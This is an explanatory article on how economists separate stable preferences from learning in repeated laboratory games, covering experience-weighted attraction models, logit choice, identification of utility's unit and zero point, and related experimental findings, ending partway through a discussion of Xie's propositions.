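# Estimating stable preferences from the choices of people who are still learning

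## Why choices made while learning are hard to read

Economists infer what people value from what they choose, and much of their laboratory evidence comes from people who make the same decision repeatedly. These people pursue what they want while still learning which actions bring it, so a researcher who wants to know their preferences has to work out how much of their behaviour came from learning. This is a problem in econometrics, the branch of economics that fits mathematical models to data, and economists have studied it mostly with simple games that people play for small sums of money.

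Take a game that two people play for many rounds. In each round one player chooses Top or Bottom while her opponent, at the same moment, chooses Left or Right. The experimenter has decided what she earns in each case and shows her the amounts in a table, which economists call a payoff matrix:

| | Opponent plays Left | Opponent plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| **She plays Top** | $8 | $0 |
| **She plays Bottom** | $3 | $3 |

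Suppose a player chooses Top three times and earns nothing because her opponent plays Right each time. From the fourth round on, she chooses Bottom and earns $3. She may have learned that Top rarely pays, having noticed that Bottom would have earned her $3 in each of the first three rounds. Or she may hate earning nothing and never have considered what Bottom would have earned. If she is tracking what each action would earn, she will gradually return to Top once her opponent starts playing Left, but if she is avoiding a bad experience, she may never go back.

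### Money and utility

The dollar amounts in the matrix are monetary payoffs, which the experimenter sets. Utility is how much the player values an outcome. It may differ from the monetary payoff, and the experimenter can only guess at it.

Weibull (2000), in *Testing game theory*, complained that experimenters carefully control the rules and the money but make little effort to find out what their subjects prefer. His example is the ultimatum game, in which a proposer suggests how to split a sum and a responder accepts the split or rejects it, leaving both with nothing. If people care only about their own earnings, the responder should accept a tenth of the money and the proposer should offer no more than that. In experiments, many proposers offer much more, and many responders reject small shares. Researchers at first took this as evidence against the theory's account of strategic reasoning.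 Weibull pointed out that the prediction rests on five assumptions together: the responder prefers a tenth to nothing, she acts on her preferences, the proposer knows both these things, he prefers nine tenths to half, and he acts on that preference. The experiments show only that at least one of these assumptions is false. A responder who prefers nothing to a tenth is acting rationally when she rejects the offer.

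Practice doesn't seem to bring everyone round to caring about the money. Veszteg and Funaki (2018), in *Monetary payoffs and utility in laboratory experiments*, repeatedly asked participants in simple two-person games how satisfied each possible outcome would leave them. Most participants (57%) tried to earn as much as they could and tended to see the games as intended, but 27% consistently read the game differently. Repetition reduced the difference between the intended and perceived games but did not eliminate it. Stated satisfaction is a rough measure of utility, so the exact shares deserve some caution. Still, a researcher who treats dollars as utility is making an assumption that seems to be wrong for quite a few subjects.

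### From experience to probabilities

A learning rule is a formula for how experience changes the chance of each choice. Most rules give each action a running score, called its attraction and written A. In a simple version, both actions start at zero, and after each round the player adds the utility she received to the score of the action she took. The rule must also specify what she adds for the action she did not take. When she played Top in round one, the $3 that Bottom would have paid was a forgone payoff. The weight she puts on forgone payoffs, relative to the ones she receives, is called delta (δ). It is 1 if she counts them in full and 0 if she ignores them.

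Attractions then have to become choices. The usual device is the logit formula, which gives the probability of choosing action j as

P(j) = exp(λAⱼ) / Σₖ exp(λAₖ)

where exp is the exponential function, the sum runs over all the available actions, and lambda (λ) measures how strongly choices respond to differences in attraction. At λ = 0 the player picks at random, with equal chances. As λ grows without limit she always takes the action with the highest score. Suppose Top stands at 0, Bottom at 9, and λ is 0.1. Then exp(0) is 1, exp(0.9) is about 2.46, and the probability of Bottom is 2.46/3.46, or 71%. Only the gap counts: scores of 100 and 109 give the same answer. The randomness is there for a practical reason as well. Under a rule without it, one choice out of line would have probability zero, and the researcher would have to throw the whole model away.

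Both explanations of the player's behaviour now fit into this machinery. In the learning explanation, utility equals dollars and δ is 1, so every round in which the opponent plays Right adds nothing to Top and 3 to Bottom. In the dislike explanation, δ is 0, and coming away with $0 has a utility of −3, while $3 and $8 are worth 3 and 8. Each empty-handed round takes 3 off Top. Once she has switched, each $3 she receives adds 3 to Bottom. Either way, Bottom's lead grows by exactly 3 a round. With λ at 0.1, the first six rounds look like this under both explanations:

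| Round | Her choice | Bottom's lead before the round | Probability of her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Top | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | Top | 3 | 0.43 |
| 3 | Top | 6 | 0.35 |
| 4 | Bottom | 9 | 0.71 |
| 5 | Bottom | 12 | 0.77 |
| 6 | Bottom | 15 | 0.82 |

Multiplying the last column gives 0.034, which is the likelihood, or the probability that a model with particular parameter values gives to the observed choices. A model in which she tosses a coin every round has a likelihood of one in 64, or 0.016, so either explanation fits better than chance. Camerer, Ho and Chong, in *Behavioural Game Theory*, calculate this product for each subject, multiply across subjects, and then search for the parameter values that maximise the result. For this player, the two explanations tie. A researcher who assumed that utility equals dollars would break the tie by that assumption alone, and would report a δ of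 1 for a woman whose δ may well be 0.

That mistake can affect estimates from real data. Xie (2019), in *Monetary Payoff and Utility Function in Adaptive Learning Models*, estimated utility and learning together on data from earlier large experiments and rejected the assumption that utility equals the monetary payoff. The subjects were risk averse, and they treated a payoff of zero dollars as a failure, much like the player in the dislike explanation. Imposing the assumption anyway distorted the learning parameters, most of all the weight on forgone payoffs.

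### Identification, and how it differs from having too little data

More rounds would not settle the matter if the opponent keeps playing Right. Bottom's lead grows by 3 a round under both explanations, so the two likelihoods are still equal after a thousand rounds. Economists say that the data do not identify the parameters. A parameter is identified if unlimited data of a given kind would determine its value, and Lewbel (2018) stresses in *The Identification Zoo* that identification logically precedes estimation. When two sets of parameter values imply the same distribution of observable data, no statistical method can reliably converge on the true one.

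The textbook example of this problem comes from supply and demand. Both affect a good's price and the quantity sold, but market records show only the points where the two curves meet. In 1915, as Lewbel recounts, the economist Philip Wright noticed that what looked like an upward-sloping demand curve for pig iron was really a supply curve, traced out by shifts in demand. Economists can separate the two curves by finding something that shifts one but not the other.

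In the game, the opponent can cause the shift by playing Left. Suppose he does so in round seven, while she is playing Bottom. She collects $3 as usual. If the learning explanation is right, she also credits Top with the $8 she missed, and Bottom's lead drops from 18 to 13. If the dislike explanation is right, she ignores the $8, and the lead rises to 21. Her chance of returning to Top in round eight is then 21% under the learning explanation and 11% under the dislike explanation. With enough rounds like this one, a researcher could tell which explanation is right.

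One such round is weak evidence, though. If she returns to Top, that choice is about twice as probable under the learning explanation. If she stays with Bottom, as expected under both explanations, the odds shift towards dislike by only 13%. More people or more rounds will fix this shortage of data, whereas a failure of identification requires a different kind of data or an extra assumption. Identification also always depends on the model, as Lewbel points out for both experiments and field data. Rounds in which the opponent plays Left separate these two explanations, but a third, with both a partial δ and a mild dislike of zero, would be harder to distinguish.

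People who work with learning models have often confused parameters that can't be identified with parameters that are hard to estimate from small samples. Salmon (2001), in *An Evaluation of Econometric Models of Adaptive Learning*, generated artificial choices from known learning rules and found that four econometric approaches all had difficulty determining which rule had produced them. Xie points out that these simulations assumed 40 subjects, a common size for an experiment at the time. Xie proves that utility and learning parameters are jointly identified under fairly weak conditions, and the estimates were reliable in simulations with around 1,000 subjects, the scale of the largest recent experiments. So at least part of the models' poor reputation comes from small samples.

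### Choice reinforcement and belief learning

During the 1990s economists compared two families of learning rule, and the player's two explanations correspond closely to them.

Choice reinforcement means learning only from the payoffs of actions actually taken. Roth and Erev (1995), in *Learning in Extensive-Form Games*, based their version on the law of effect, the finding that people and animals tend to repeat choices that turned out well. Each player starts with a number, called a propensity, for every action. Each round's payoff is added to the propensity of the action played, and the others stay the same. The chance of choosing an action is its propensity divided by the total, a simpler formula than the logit. If two actions have propensities of 5 each, a payoff of 3 raises the chance of the chosen action from 50% to 8/13, or about 62%. Once the propensities have grown to 50 each, the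 same payoff raises it only to about 51%, so learning is fast at first and then slows, which also matches what psychologists observe. The player doesn't need to know that she has an opponent.

In belief learning, she forms an expectation of what the opponent will do from how often he has played each action, works out what each of her own actions would earn on average against that, and favours the best. After seeing him play Right in all six rounds, she expects Right again, so Bottom would earn her $3 and Top nothing. Her own past earnings play no special part. Belief learning is equivalent to counting forgone payoffs in full, because the running total in the learning explanation is the average payoff against the opponent's past play multiplied by the number of rounds.

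Both families of models had successes. Erev and Roth (1998), in *Predicting How People Play Games*, gathered every experiment they could find with at least 100 rounds of a game in which standard theory makes a single prediction, that players should randomise in certain proportions. Even a one-parameter reinforcement model predicted behaviour better than the theory did. Camerer and Ho (1997), in *Experience-weighted Attraction Learning in Normal Form Games*, showed that choice reinforcement and a class of belief learning models are special cases of a more general rule, experience-weighted attraction. Their estimates of δ were around one half.

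All these comparisons depend on what counts as a good outcome. In Roth and Erev's basic rule, a payoff of zero changes nothing, so three rounds that pay nothing would leave the player as likely to choose Top as before. If zero counts as a disappointment, the same rule makes her less likely to choose it. In ordinary theories of choice, adding the same amount to every utility leaves choices unchanged, but *Empirical properties and identification of adaptive learning models in behavioral game theory* (Xie, 2021) shows that it can change them while people are learning. An economist who sets the zero point wrongly may therefore classify a reinforcement learner as a belief learner.

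### Why economists study this in the laboratory

Someone who watches a shopper give up a brand of coffee does not know what the shopper had heard about it, which other brands she had tried, or how much she would have enjoyed them. In a laboratory game, the experimenter knows nearly all the equivalent facts. Camerer and colleagues note that the laboratory controls what players know, when they move, and what their payoffs are. The computer stores every choice and all the feedback, so the researcher can use the payoff matrix and the opponent's action to find what a player would have earned from a different choice in any round. *Comparing Learning Models With Ideal Micro Experimental Data Sets* uses such an experiment, in which subjects played a game with two actions each for 60 rounds, against either the same opponent throughout or a randomly chosen one.

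Controlling the feedback players receive also lets researchers rule out some explanations. In an ultimatum game, a proposer whose offer is rejected does not find out which offers the responder would have accepted. Roth and Erev used this as a reason to avoid any learning rule that requires that information. They also noted that even data as rich as theirs do not show what players believe at the start or how they revise those beliefs, and the data do not show players' utility either.

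If preferences and learning are hard to separate under these conditions, they will be even harder to separate in ordinary life, where an observer has less information. It therefore helps to know which parameters researchers could separate with unlimited laboratory data, and what goes wrong when they estimate them from the few dozen people and few dozen rounds they usually have. The same problem arises in inverse reinforcement learning, where AI researchers build machines that infer what people value from what they do. It is unclear how reliable those inferences are when people are still learning what their options are worth.

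## How experience-weighted attraction works and is fitted

Experience-weighted attraction (EWA) is a general learning rule that includes both choice reinforcement and belief learning as special cases. It keeps the weight δ on forgone payoffs and adds a count of past experience. Two more parameters, phi (φ) and rho (ρ), control how quickly old attractions and old experience fade, respectively.

### The two updating equations

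After each round t, the player first updates her count of experience, N:

N(t) = ρN(t − 1) + 1

She then updates the attraction of every action j:

Aⱼ(t) = [φN(t − 1)Aⱼ(t − 1) + (δ + (1 − δ)·chosenⱼ)·payoffⱼ] / N(t)

Camerer and Ho published the rule in this form in 1999. *Towards a taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 × 2 games* (Pangallo, Sanders and colleagues, 2022) uses the same form with slightly different letters. Aⱼ(t − 1) is the attraction that action j had before the round, and φ is the share of it that she carries forward. Payoffⱼ is the payoff that action j gave, or would have given, against the opponent's actual move. Chosenⱼ is 1 if she took action j and 0 if she didn't, so the bracket in front of the payoff equals 1 for the action she took and δ for every other action. In the first equation, ρ is the share of her old experience that still counts. λ is used only afterwards, in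 the logit formula.

Dividing by N(t) makes each new payoff matter less to an experienced player. If ρ is 0, N stays at 1 after every round and attractions are totals. If ρ is 1, N grows by one each round without limit. For values of ρ in between, N settles at 1/(1 − ρ), as Pangallo and colleagues note, which is 10 when ρ is 0.9.

The difference between ρ and φ determines how large attractions can become. Suppose a player takes Bottom every round and earns $3 each time. Bottom's attraction approaches 3(1 − ρ)/(1 − φ). This limit is 3, the average payoff, when both parameters are 0.9, but it is 30 when φ is 0.9 and ρ is 0. At the same λ, a player with the second pair of values will end up much less likely to switch away from Bottom. In their later work, Camerer, Ho and Chong write ρ as φ(1 − κ), so that kappa (κ) is 0 when attractions are averages and 1 when they are totals.

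Camerer and colleagues attach a psychological meaning to each parameter. They link δ to imagination, regret, and the reliability of a player's information about forgone payoffs. A low φ may mean that the player forgets, or that she thinks her opponent has changed and deliberately discards old information. They also suggest that learning may combine an automatic process that reinforces whatever she did with a slower one in which she considers what she could have earned instead. On that reading, δ measures the strength of the slower process. The equations don't depend on these interpretations, so a good fit isn't evidence for them.

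### Two rounds by hand

In the same game, Top pays $8 against Left and nothing against Right, and Bottom always pays $3. Suppose the player initially expects her opponent to play either action with equal chance. Top is then worth $4 on average, so her starting attractions are 4 for Top and 3 for Bottom. Let N(0) = 1, δ = 0.5, φ = 0.9, ρ = 0.5 and λ = 0.5. Top's attraction is higher by 1, which gives her a 62% chance of choosing it in round one.

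She chooses Top, the opponent plays Right, and she earns nothing. Bottom would have paid $3. Her experience becomes 0.5 × 1 + 1 = 1.5, and the attractions become

- Top: (0.9 × 1 × 4 + 1 × 0) / 1.5 = 2.40
- Bottom: (0.9 × 1 × 3 + 0.5 × 3) / 1.5 = 2.80

Bottom now leads by 0.40, so her chance of choosing Top falls to 45%.

In round two she chooses Bottom and the opponent plays Left. She earns $3 and misses $8. Experience rises to 0.5 × 1.5 + 1 = 1.75, and

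- Top: (0.9 × 1.5 × 2.40 + 0.5 × 8) / 1.75 = 4.14
- Bottom: (0.9 × 1.5 × 2.80 + 1 × 3) / 1.75 = 3.87

Top again has the higher attraction because the $8 she missed counts as $4 at half weight, more than the $3 she earned. Her chance of choosing Top in round three is 53%.

### Which settings give which rule

If δ and ρ are both 0, the equations reduce to cumulative choice reinforcement, in which received payoffs add up. If δ is 0 but ρ equals φ, the learner reinforces by average payoff instead.

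With δ at 1 and ρ equal to φ, she follows weighted fictitious play, which is belief learning with older rounds counting for less. Scores and beliefs still lead to the same attractions. Her starting belief amounts to half a round of Left and half a round of Right. With φ at 0.9, after the opponent plays Right these weights become 0.45 and 1.45, so she expects Left with probability 0.45/1.90, and Top is worth 8 × 0.45/1.90, or 1.89. The EWA equation gives (0.9 × 4 + 0)/1.90, which is also 1.89.

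When φ is 1, all past rounds count equally, which is ordinary fictitious play. When φ is 0, only the last round counts, and a player with a very high λ best responds to the opponent's last move. The table shows four settings applied to the same two rounds, with the same starting attractions and λ still at 0.5.

| Rule | δ | φ | ρ | Chance of Top in round 2 | Chance of Top in round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
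| EWA, as worked above | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 45% | 53% |
| Cumulative choice reinforcement | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 61% | 25% |
| Weighted fictitious play | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 37% | 64% |
| (Noisy) best response to the last round | 1 | 0 | 0 | 18% | 92% |

The settings can also change which outcome players settle on. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players earns more by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate. Pangallo and colleagues show that mutual cooperation is never stable under fictitious play but can be under choice reinforcement, because players who ignore forgone payoffs never notice that defecting would have earned them more. Since δ varies between these two cases, they can calculate the value of δ at which cooperation stops being stable for given payoffs.

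### How researchers fit the rule

Researchers fit EWA by maximum likelihood. They run the two equations through each subject's history and, as with the simpler rule, search for the parameter values that make the observed choices most probable. In the two rounds above, the player chose Top and then Bottom, which has a likelihood of 0.62 × 0.55 = 0.34 under the EWA settings. The likelihood is 0.24 under choice reinforcement, 0.40 under weighted fictitious play, and 0.51 under best response to the last round. The crudest rule fits best here, but two choices provide little evidence for choosing among the rules.

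The equations also need starting attractions. Only differences between attractions affect logit choices, so a researcher can set one starting attraction to zero and estimate the rest, but a game with 14 actions then needs 13 extra parameters. To avoid estimating these, the researcher can choose starting attractions that reproduce subjects' first-round choices. If 62% of them chose Top and λ is 0.5, Top's starting attraction must be about 1 higher than the other action's. Camerer and colleagues used this method for most of their comparisons. They also tried predicting the first round from a separate theory, in which some players choose at random, others respond to those players, others respond to a mixture of both, and so on. In the example, a player who responds to random players would start with attractions of exactly 4 and 3.

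N(0) measures how much experience the player starts with and works like the strength of a prior belief. Camerer and colleagues found that it made little difference to fit and fixed it at 1. The researcher also has to choose whether to use the logit formula. In *Experience-Weighted Attraction Learning in Coordination Games*, Camerer and Ho (1998) compared it with a power formula, in which the chance of an action is proportional to its attraction raised to some power, and found that the logit never fitted worse.

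Because EWA contains the simpler rules, it can't fit worse than they do on the data used to estimate it. A fair comparison has to penalise the extra parameters or use new data. In later work, Camerer and colleagues estimate the parameters on 70% of the subjects and, without re-estimating them, predict every choice of the remaining 30%. Each prediction uses what the new subject has done and seen up to that round. This method guards well against overfitting, but it can't distinguish the learning explanation from the dislike explanation when a new player's opponent always plays Right, because both would predict that player's choices equally well.

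The payoffs in the equations are monetary. Camerer and colleagues converted them all to dollars to compare games, and subtracted the lowest payoff in each game so that none was negative. In one game, payoffs ran from −217 to 123 points, so the subtraction turns a loss of 50 points into a gain of 167. This convention treats utility as money and fixes the zero point, which matters while people are learning.

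### What Camerer and Ho found

For *Experience-weighted Attraction Learning in Normal Form Games*, Camerer and Ho used data from three kinds of game. In the constant-sum games, whatever one player won, the other lost. In the median-action games, each member of a group picked a number, and their earnings depended on that number and the group's median. In the beauty contests, each player chose a number from 0 to 100, and the prize went to whoever came closest to a set fraction of the average.

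With δ near one half, a dollar missed counted for about half as much as a dollar received. In the published estimates, φ was between about 0.8 and 1, which means that players carried forward most of their old attractions. ρ ranged from 0 to φ, so attractions behaved like totals in some games and like averages in others. These figures describe a representative player, since the estimation gave everyone in a data set the same parameters.

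Statistical tests generally rejected both special cases of EWA, choice reinforcement and belief learning, in favour of the full model. In the working-paper version, choice reinforcement often fitted the estimation data better than belief learning but predicted the held-out data worse.

The exception was that belief models did better in some of the constant-sum games. Mookherjee and Sopher, who ran those experiments, had interpreted their results differently. In *Learning and Decision Costs in Experimental Constant Sum Games* (1997), they had subjects play games with four or six actions each, at different stakes. They concluded that the best model was one in which players favour actions according to their average past payoff, which is closer to choice reinforcement than to belief learning.

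The disagreement is less surprising given how little the models differ in accuracy on these data. When Camerer and colleagues later compared five learning models and an equilibrium model on them, the average probability that each model gave to the subjects' actual choices (a geometric average, calculated from the published likelihoods) was between 23.1% and 23.7%. The action each model rated most likely was the one the subject took in 33% to 36% of cases, compared with 21% for random guessing. Players in these games have good reason to be unpredictable. A ranking based on half a percentage point is probably weak evidence about whether they were forming beliefs.

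The models differ much more in accuracy in other games. In beauty contests, most players win nothing in most rounds, so choice reinforcement gives them almost nothing to learn from and adapts far too slowly. In a game about patent races, the reinforcement model predicted best and weighted fictitious play did badly. Each of the older families predicts well in some games, and EWA's main advantage is that it rarely predicts much worse than the best model in any of them.

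### Self-tuning EWA

That flexibility makes it hard to predict behaviour in a new game, because a researcher doesn't know which parameter values to use. Camerer and colleagues plotted estimates from 20 data sets and found them scattered over much of the possible range, though the estimates for many of the games in which players should randomise clustered at low values of δ. Critics also complained that EWA had too many parameters. It has five, counting λ and N(0).

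Self-tuning EWA responds to both problems by replacing φ, δ and the growth rate of attractions with functions of the player's experience, which leaves only λ to estimate. The main function sets φ by detecting changes in the opponent's play. After each round, it compares how often the opponent has played each action over the whole history with the opponent's latest action. It squares the differences and adds them to get a surprise index, S, and then sets φ = 1 − S/2.

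Suppose the opponent plays Right for six rounds and Left in the seventh. The history is now 6/7 Right and 1/7 Left, while the latest round is all Left. The surprise index is (6/7)² + (6/7)², or 1.47, and φ drops from 1 to 0.27. The player discards most of what she learned, because the opponent seems to have changed. (In practice the formula is smoother, starting at 0.5 and giving this calculation more weight as rounds go by.) If the opponent had been switching all along, one more switch would be less surprising, and φ would stay higher.

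The weight on forgone payoffs, δ, equals φ in games where each player should settle on one action. In games where players should randomise, δ is φ divided by the number of actions they should use. The growth rate depends on how concentrated a player's own choices have been.

The test covered seven games, including the constant-sum games, beauty contests and patent races. When Camerer and colleagues estimated parameters separately for each game, full EWA predicted the choices of held-out subjects slightly better overall than the self-tuning version. Its total log likelihood was −6,730, against −6,853 for the self-tuning version (closer to zero is better). They then required each model to use the same parameters in every game, except λ.

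| Model | Log likelihood, common parameters | Average probability of the actual choice |
|---|---|---|
| Self-tuning EWA | −6,852 | 23% |
| Full EWA | −7,100 | 22% |
| Weighted fictitious play | −7,935 | 18% |
| Choice reinforcement | −9,128 | 14% |

The self-tuning version ranks first here partly because the restriction did not affect its only parameter, λ, which was still free to vary. But the version was designed to need few estimated parameters, since its functions supply different values for different games without estimation.

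To check that they hadn't just tailored the functions to seven games, Camerer and colleagues announced at conferences that they would analyse any data sent to them by the end of 2001. The first set they analysed came from more beauty contests, and on it self-tuning EWA did worse than full EWA and belief learning but better than choice reinforcement. Camerer, Ho and Chong's *Functional EWA*, which uses an earlier name for the self-tuning model, added three more games. It reported that one of the two EWA versions generally predicted best, although a type of reinforcement did well in games where players should randomise. Ho, Camerer and Chong's *The Economics of Learning Models* also reported that subjects would have earned more by following most models' recommendations, with the largest gain from self-tuning EWA.

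These features make the model useful for predicting play in a new game, but much less suited to measuring a person. The player who ignores forgone payoffs and the player who counts them in full face the same opponent, so the functions assign them the same φ and the same δ. In round seven of the example, both would get a δ of about 0.27, although their true values are 0 and 1 respectively. The model can then represent the difference between them only as a difference in λ or as noise. Camerer and colleagues also designed the functions to resemble average estimates from earlier games, and those estimates assumed that utility equals money. If that assumption distorted the estimates, the functions may be distorted too, and there is no longer a free δ that could reveal it.

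### EWA in 2025 and 2026

Much recent work uses EWA as a benchmark for newer models. *A neural signature of adaptive mentalization* and *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026) compare it with models in which players reason about how deeply their opponents are thinking. *The Influence of Human-inspired Agentic Sophistication in LLM-driven Strategic Reasoners* (2025) uses the self-tuning version as a benchmark for players built from language models. The researchers tuned λ by hand, which is reasonable for a benchmark but doesn't measure anyone's λ.

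Standard EWA has one attraction per action, so it cannot represent a habit such as switching to Paper after losing with Rock. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) extends the rule for repeated rock-paper-scissors by giving the player a separate set of attractions for each possible history of the last two rounds. Two players with three actions each can produce 81 such histories, and any one person will meet most of them only a few times.

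James Bland re-estimates EWA in *Application*, a chapter of his online textbook. His data come from an experiment published by Cason, Friedman and Hopkins in 2010, in which subjects played rock-paper-scissors with a fourth action called Dumb. Each point was worth five cents to some subjects and two cents to others. If people respond to dollars with a constant λ, the five-cent group should respond two and a half times as strongly to a point as the two-cent group. A design like this therefore lets a researcher check part of the money convention.

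Biologists use the name "experience-weighted attraction" for a rule that also includes what an animal has seen others do. *The growing methodological toolkit for identifying and studying social learning and culture* describes how such models separate social experience from an animal's own rewards, and *Wild parrots exhibit age-dependent conformity when learning about novel food* applies one to parrots choosing between almonds of different colours.

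Clinical research sometimes uses the name for a narrower model than the 1999 rule. The version in *The relationship between anxious traits and learning about changes in stochasticity* has φ and ρ but no δ, and it updates only the option a person chose. Unchosen options keep their old values, whereas in Camerer and Ho's equations their attractions change every round. A φ of 0.9 therefore describes different behaviour in that study than in an economics experiment.

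## Which utility and learning parameters can be told apart

A program that fits EWA will always return values for δ, φ, ρ and λ, but some depend on how the researcher chose to measure utility. Utility has no natural unit or zero, so the researcher has to choose a scale, as with Celsius or Fahrenheit for temperature. In a learning model, the unit can't be separated from λ, and the position of the zero affects the choices the model predicts. Xie analyzes both problems and proves which kinds of data would solve them.

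### The unit of utility

The player whose starting attractions are 4 for Top and 3 for Bottom chooses Top 62% of the time when λ is 0.5. Doubling all her utilities and both starting attractions while halving λ to 0.25 leaves that probability and every later one unchanged. Attractions are weighted sums of utilities, so they double in every round. The logit formula uses only λ times the gap between attractions, and 0.25 × 2 equals 0.5 × 1. We therefore cannot tell from any record of her choices whether she chooses precisely or a dollar means a lot to her.

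Researchers who report a value for λ have set a dollar equal to one unit of utility. Xie instead fixes λ at 1, which measures utility by its effect on choice. Either convention is fine for predicting behaviour, but comparisons between people are ambiguous. If one subject's estimated λ is twice another's, she may be twice as responsive to the same preferences, or she may be equally responsive and value money twice as much.

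Comparisons between games are safer. If people value money the same way in two games, a researcher can fix λ in one and estimate it in the other. This would show, for example, whether players respond more sharply to payoff differences in coordination games, where both gain by choosing the same action, than in matching pennies, where one player gains from a match and the other from a mismatch.

The scale of N, the count of past experience, also cannot be identified when the weights may change freely over time, because multiplying utility, N and the weight on old attractions by the same number leaves every attraction unchanged. Xie therefore fixes the starting value of N at 1. Under EWA's own formula for N, the starting value can be estimated in principle, but the estimates are usually poor.

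### The zero of utility

If we add a constant c to every utility, an EWA player credits the action she took with c more and every other action with δc more. Dividing by the experience count N(t) gives the chosen action a gain of (1 − δ)c/N(t) over the others, which is zero only if δ = 1.

A small example shows how much this can matter. Let λ be 1, δ be 0.5 and ρ be 0, so that N stays at 1, and let both attractions start at zero. The player picks an action and earns $4, and the other action would also have paid $4. The table gives her chance of repeating the choice under three utility functions, where m is the payoff in dollars.

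| Utility | Credit to the action she took | Credit to the other action | Chance of repeating |
|---|---|---|---|
| m | 4 | 2 | 0.88 |
| m − 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| m − 6 | −2 | −1 | 0.27 |

Most economists would say these three functions represent the same preferences, because each extra dollar adds one unit of utility under all of them and they rank every gamble in the same order. Yet the first player nearly always repeats her last action and the third usually switches, although neither action did better than the other. This is because the player treats a payoff with utility above zero as a success and one below zero as a failure, and she attributes most of the success or failure of a $4 payoff to the action she took.

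The usual assumption that utility equals money puts this line at $0. Xie finds that implausible for many games. In a coordination game where both players could have earned a good sum, someone who earns little or nothing probably regards the round as a failure. Paying subjects in lottery tickets, a standard way to remove the effect of risk attitudes, doesn't solve this problem, because it makes the utility function linear but doesn't show where its zero is.

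### Moving the zero in the laboratory

An experimenter can test whether people react to the level of payoffs by adding a constant to all of them. *The effect of adding a constant to all payoffs* (Erev, Bereby-Meyer and Roth, 1999) starts from an earlier study in which subjects guessed 500 times which of two events would occur. One event came up 70% of the time, so the best policy was always to guess that one. One group earned 4 points for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one, a second earned 2 or lost 2, and a third earned 0 or lost 4. A correct guess was therefore worth 4 points more than a wrong one in every group. The subjects who could only gain were slower to settle on the more common event than those who could lose.

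Erev and colleagues found a smaller effect of the same kind in a two-player game. In each of 500 rounds, a player's chance of winning depended on both players' choices. Players chose the action with the better record in 63% of rounds when the payoffs were 0 and 1, and in 68% when they were −0.5 and 0.5.

If the zero point were fixed, a bigger constant would have a bigger effect, since (1 − δ)c grows with c. To test this, Erev and colleagues repeated the guessing task with payoffs of 2 and 6 for some students and −6 and −2 for others. The two groups' payoffs differed by eight points, whereas a two-point difference had been enough to slow learning in the earlier study. They also adjusted the starting sums to make total earnings comparable. They found no significant difference between the groups, and both learned about as slowly as the people who had earned 0 or 4. With 28 students in all, the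 experiment could easily have missed a modest effect, but the learning model they were testing had predicted a large one.

So people do respond to the zero, but the zero seems to move. Erev and colleagues tried two kinds of explanation. In one, the reference point follows recent payoffs and moves faster when those payoffs are far from the average. In the other, people pick whichever option has produced losses less often, a strategy that is no use when every outcome is a loss or none is. The loss-avoiding strategy fitted the guessing tasks better, but the moving reference point better predicted twelve earlier games. Under either explanation, a researcher who estimates c in one game would have trouble applying it to another with higher pay.

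### Zero point or force of habit

A player with a high c repeats her choices more, and so does a player with a habit. Psychologists call the tendency to repeat a choice whatever came of it choice perseveration. In EWA, the two can be exactly the same thing. Write the utility of action j as vⱼ + c and keep N at 1, so that the attraction becomes

Aⱼ(t) = φAⱼ(t − 1) + (δ + (1 − δ)·chosenⱼ)·(vⱼ + c)

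Multiplying out the c gives

Aⱼ(t) = φAⱼ(t − 1) + (δ + (1 − δ)·chosenⱼ)·vⱼ + δc + (1 − δ)c·chosenⱼ

Every action receives δc, so it cancels out of the logit choice probabilities. The last term is a bonus for the action the player has just taken, regardless of its payoff. A share φ of the bonus remains in the next round, φ² in the one after, and so on. Each action's accumulated bonus is therefore (1 − δ)c times a count of how often she has taken it, with older choices counting for less. A model of a habit that grows with repetition and fades with disuse could well have the same formula.

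When δ is 0.5, a player whose utility is m and who has no habits behaves exactly like one whose utility is m − 4 and whose habit adds 2 to the attraction of her latest action. We can't tell them apart by changing the payoff matrix, because a habit of strength h always has the same effect as adding h/(1 − δ) to the utility of every outcome.

To separate the effect of c from habit, an experimenter would have to change δ and leave everything else alone. For example, if hiding the forgone payoffs lowered δ from 0.5 to 0, the effect of c would double and the effect of habit would stay the same. This assumes that people's habits are equally strong whether or not they see the forgone payoffs. A researcher could also assume that habit depends only on the latest choice while the bonus from c lasts for several rounds, but then the two effects could be told apart only because of that assumption.

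Yechiam and Ert (2007), in *Evaluating the reliance on past choices in adaptive learning models*, devised a test of how much a learning model's predictions rely on past choices. They had 48 students choose repeatedly among three buttons, one safe and two riskier. For each student, they then constructed an artificial player who pressed the same buttons in the same order but received the same payoff every time. The payoffs could not explain this player's choices, so a model that still predicted them was relying on the player's earlier choices.

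They compared two learning rules. Under the first, a form of choice reinforcement, all scores fade each round and the chosen option's payoff is added to its score. The second moves the chosen option's score part of the way towards the latest payoff and leaves the other scores alone. The fading rule predicted the students' next choices better, but in 41% of cases it did no better with the real payoffs than with identical ones, compared with 22% for the other rule. Its parameters were also somewhat worse at predicting the same student's choices in a task with different payoffs. The fading rule copies past choices so well because, when every payoff is c and δ is 0, its scores equal c times the fading count of those choices.

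Researchers can also model habit explicitly. Friedman, Rabanal and colleagues (2021) allowed for some inertia in a logit model and still found that players respond strongly when another action would have paid more. So habit is unlikely to account for all the apparent attention to forgone payoffs, although it could distort the estimate of δ.

### What unlimited data would reveal

Xie uses a learning rule that is more general than EWA. Players may carry forward different shares of old attractions for the action they chose (φ₁) and for those they did not choose (φ₀). They may also weight forgone utility differently when it is lower than what they received (δ₀) and when it is at least as high (δ₁). EWA is the case in which φ₀ = φ₁ and δ₀ = δ₁. Utility can be any increasing function of money. Xie proves four propositions about what a researcher could learn from an unlimited number of subjects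 who each play at least three rounds, once λ and the starting value of N are fixed.

By Proposition 1, adding a constant to utility leaves all choices unchanged only if players count forgone utility in full and forget chosen and unchosen actions at the same rate. Belief learning meets both conditions, but choice reinforcement does not. Researchers can therefore test belief learning, because a belief learner's choices shouldn't depend on the level of utility.

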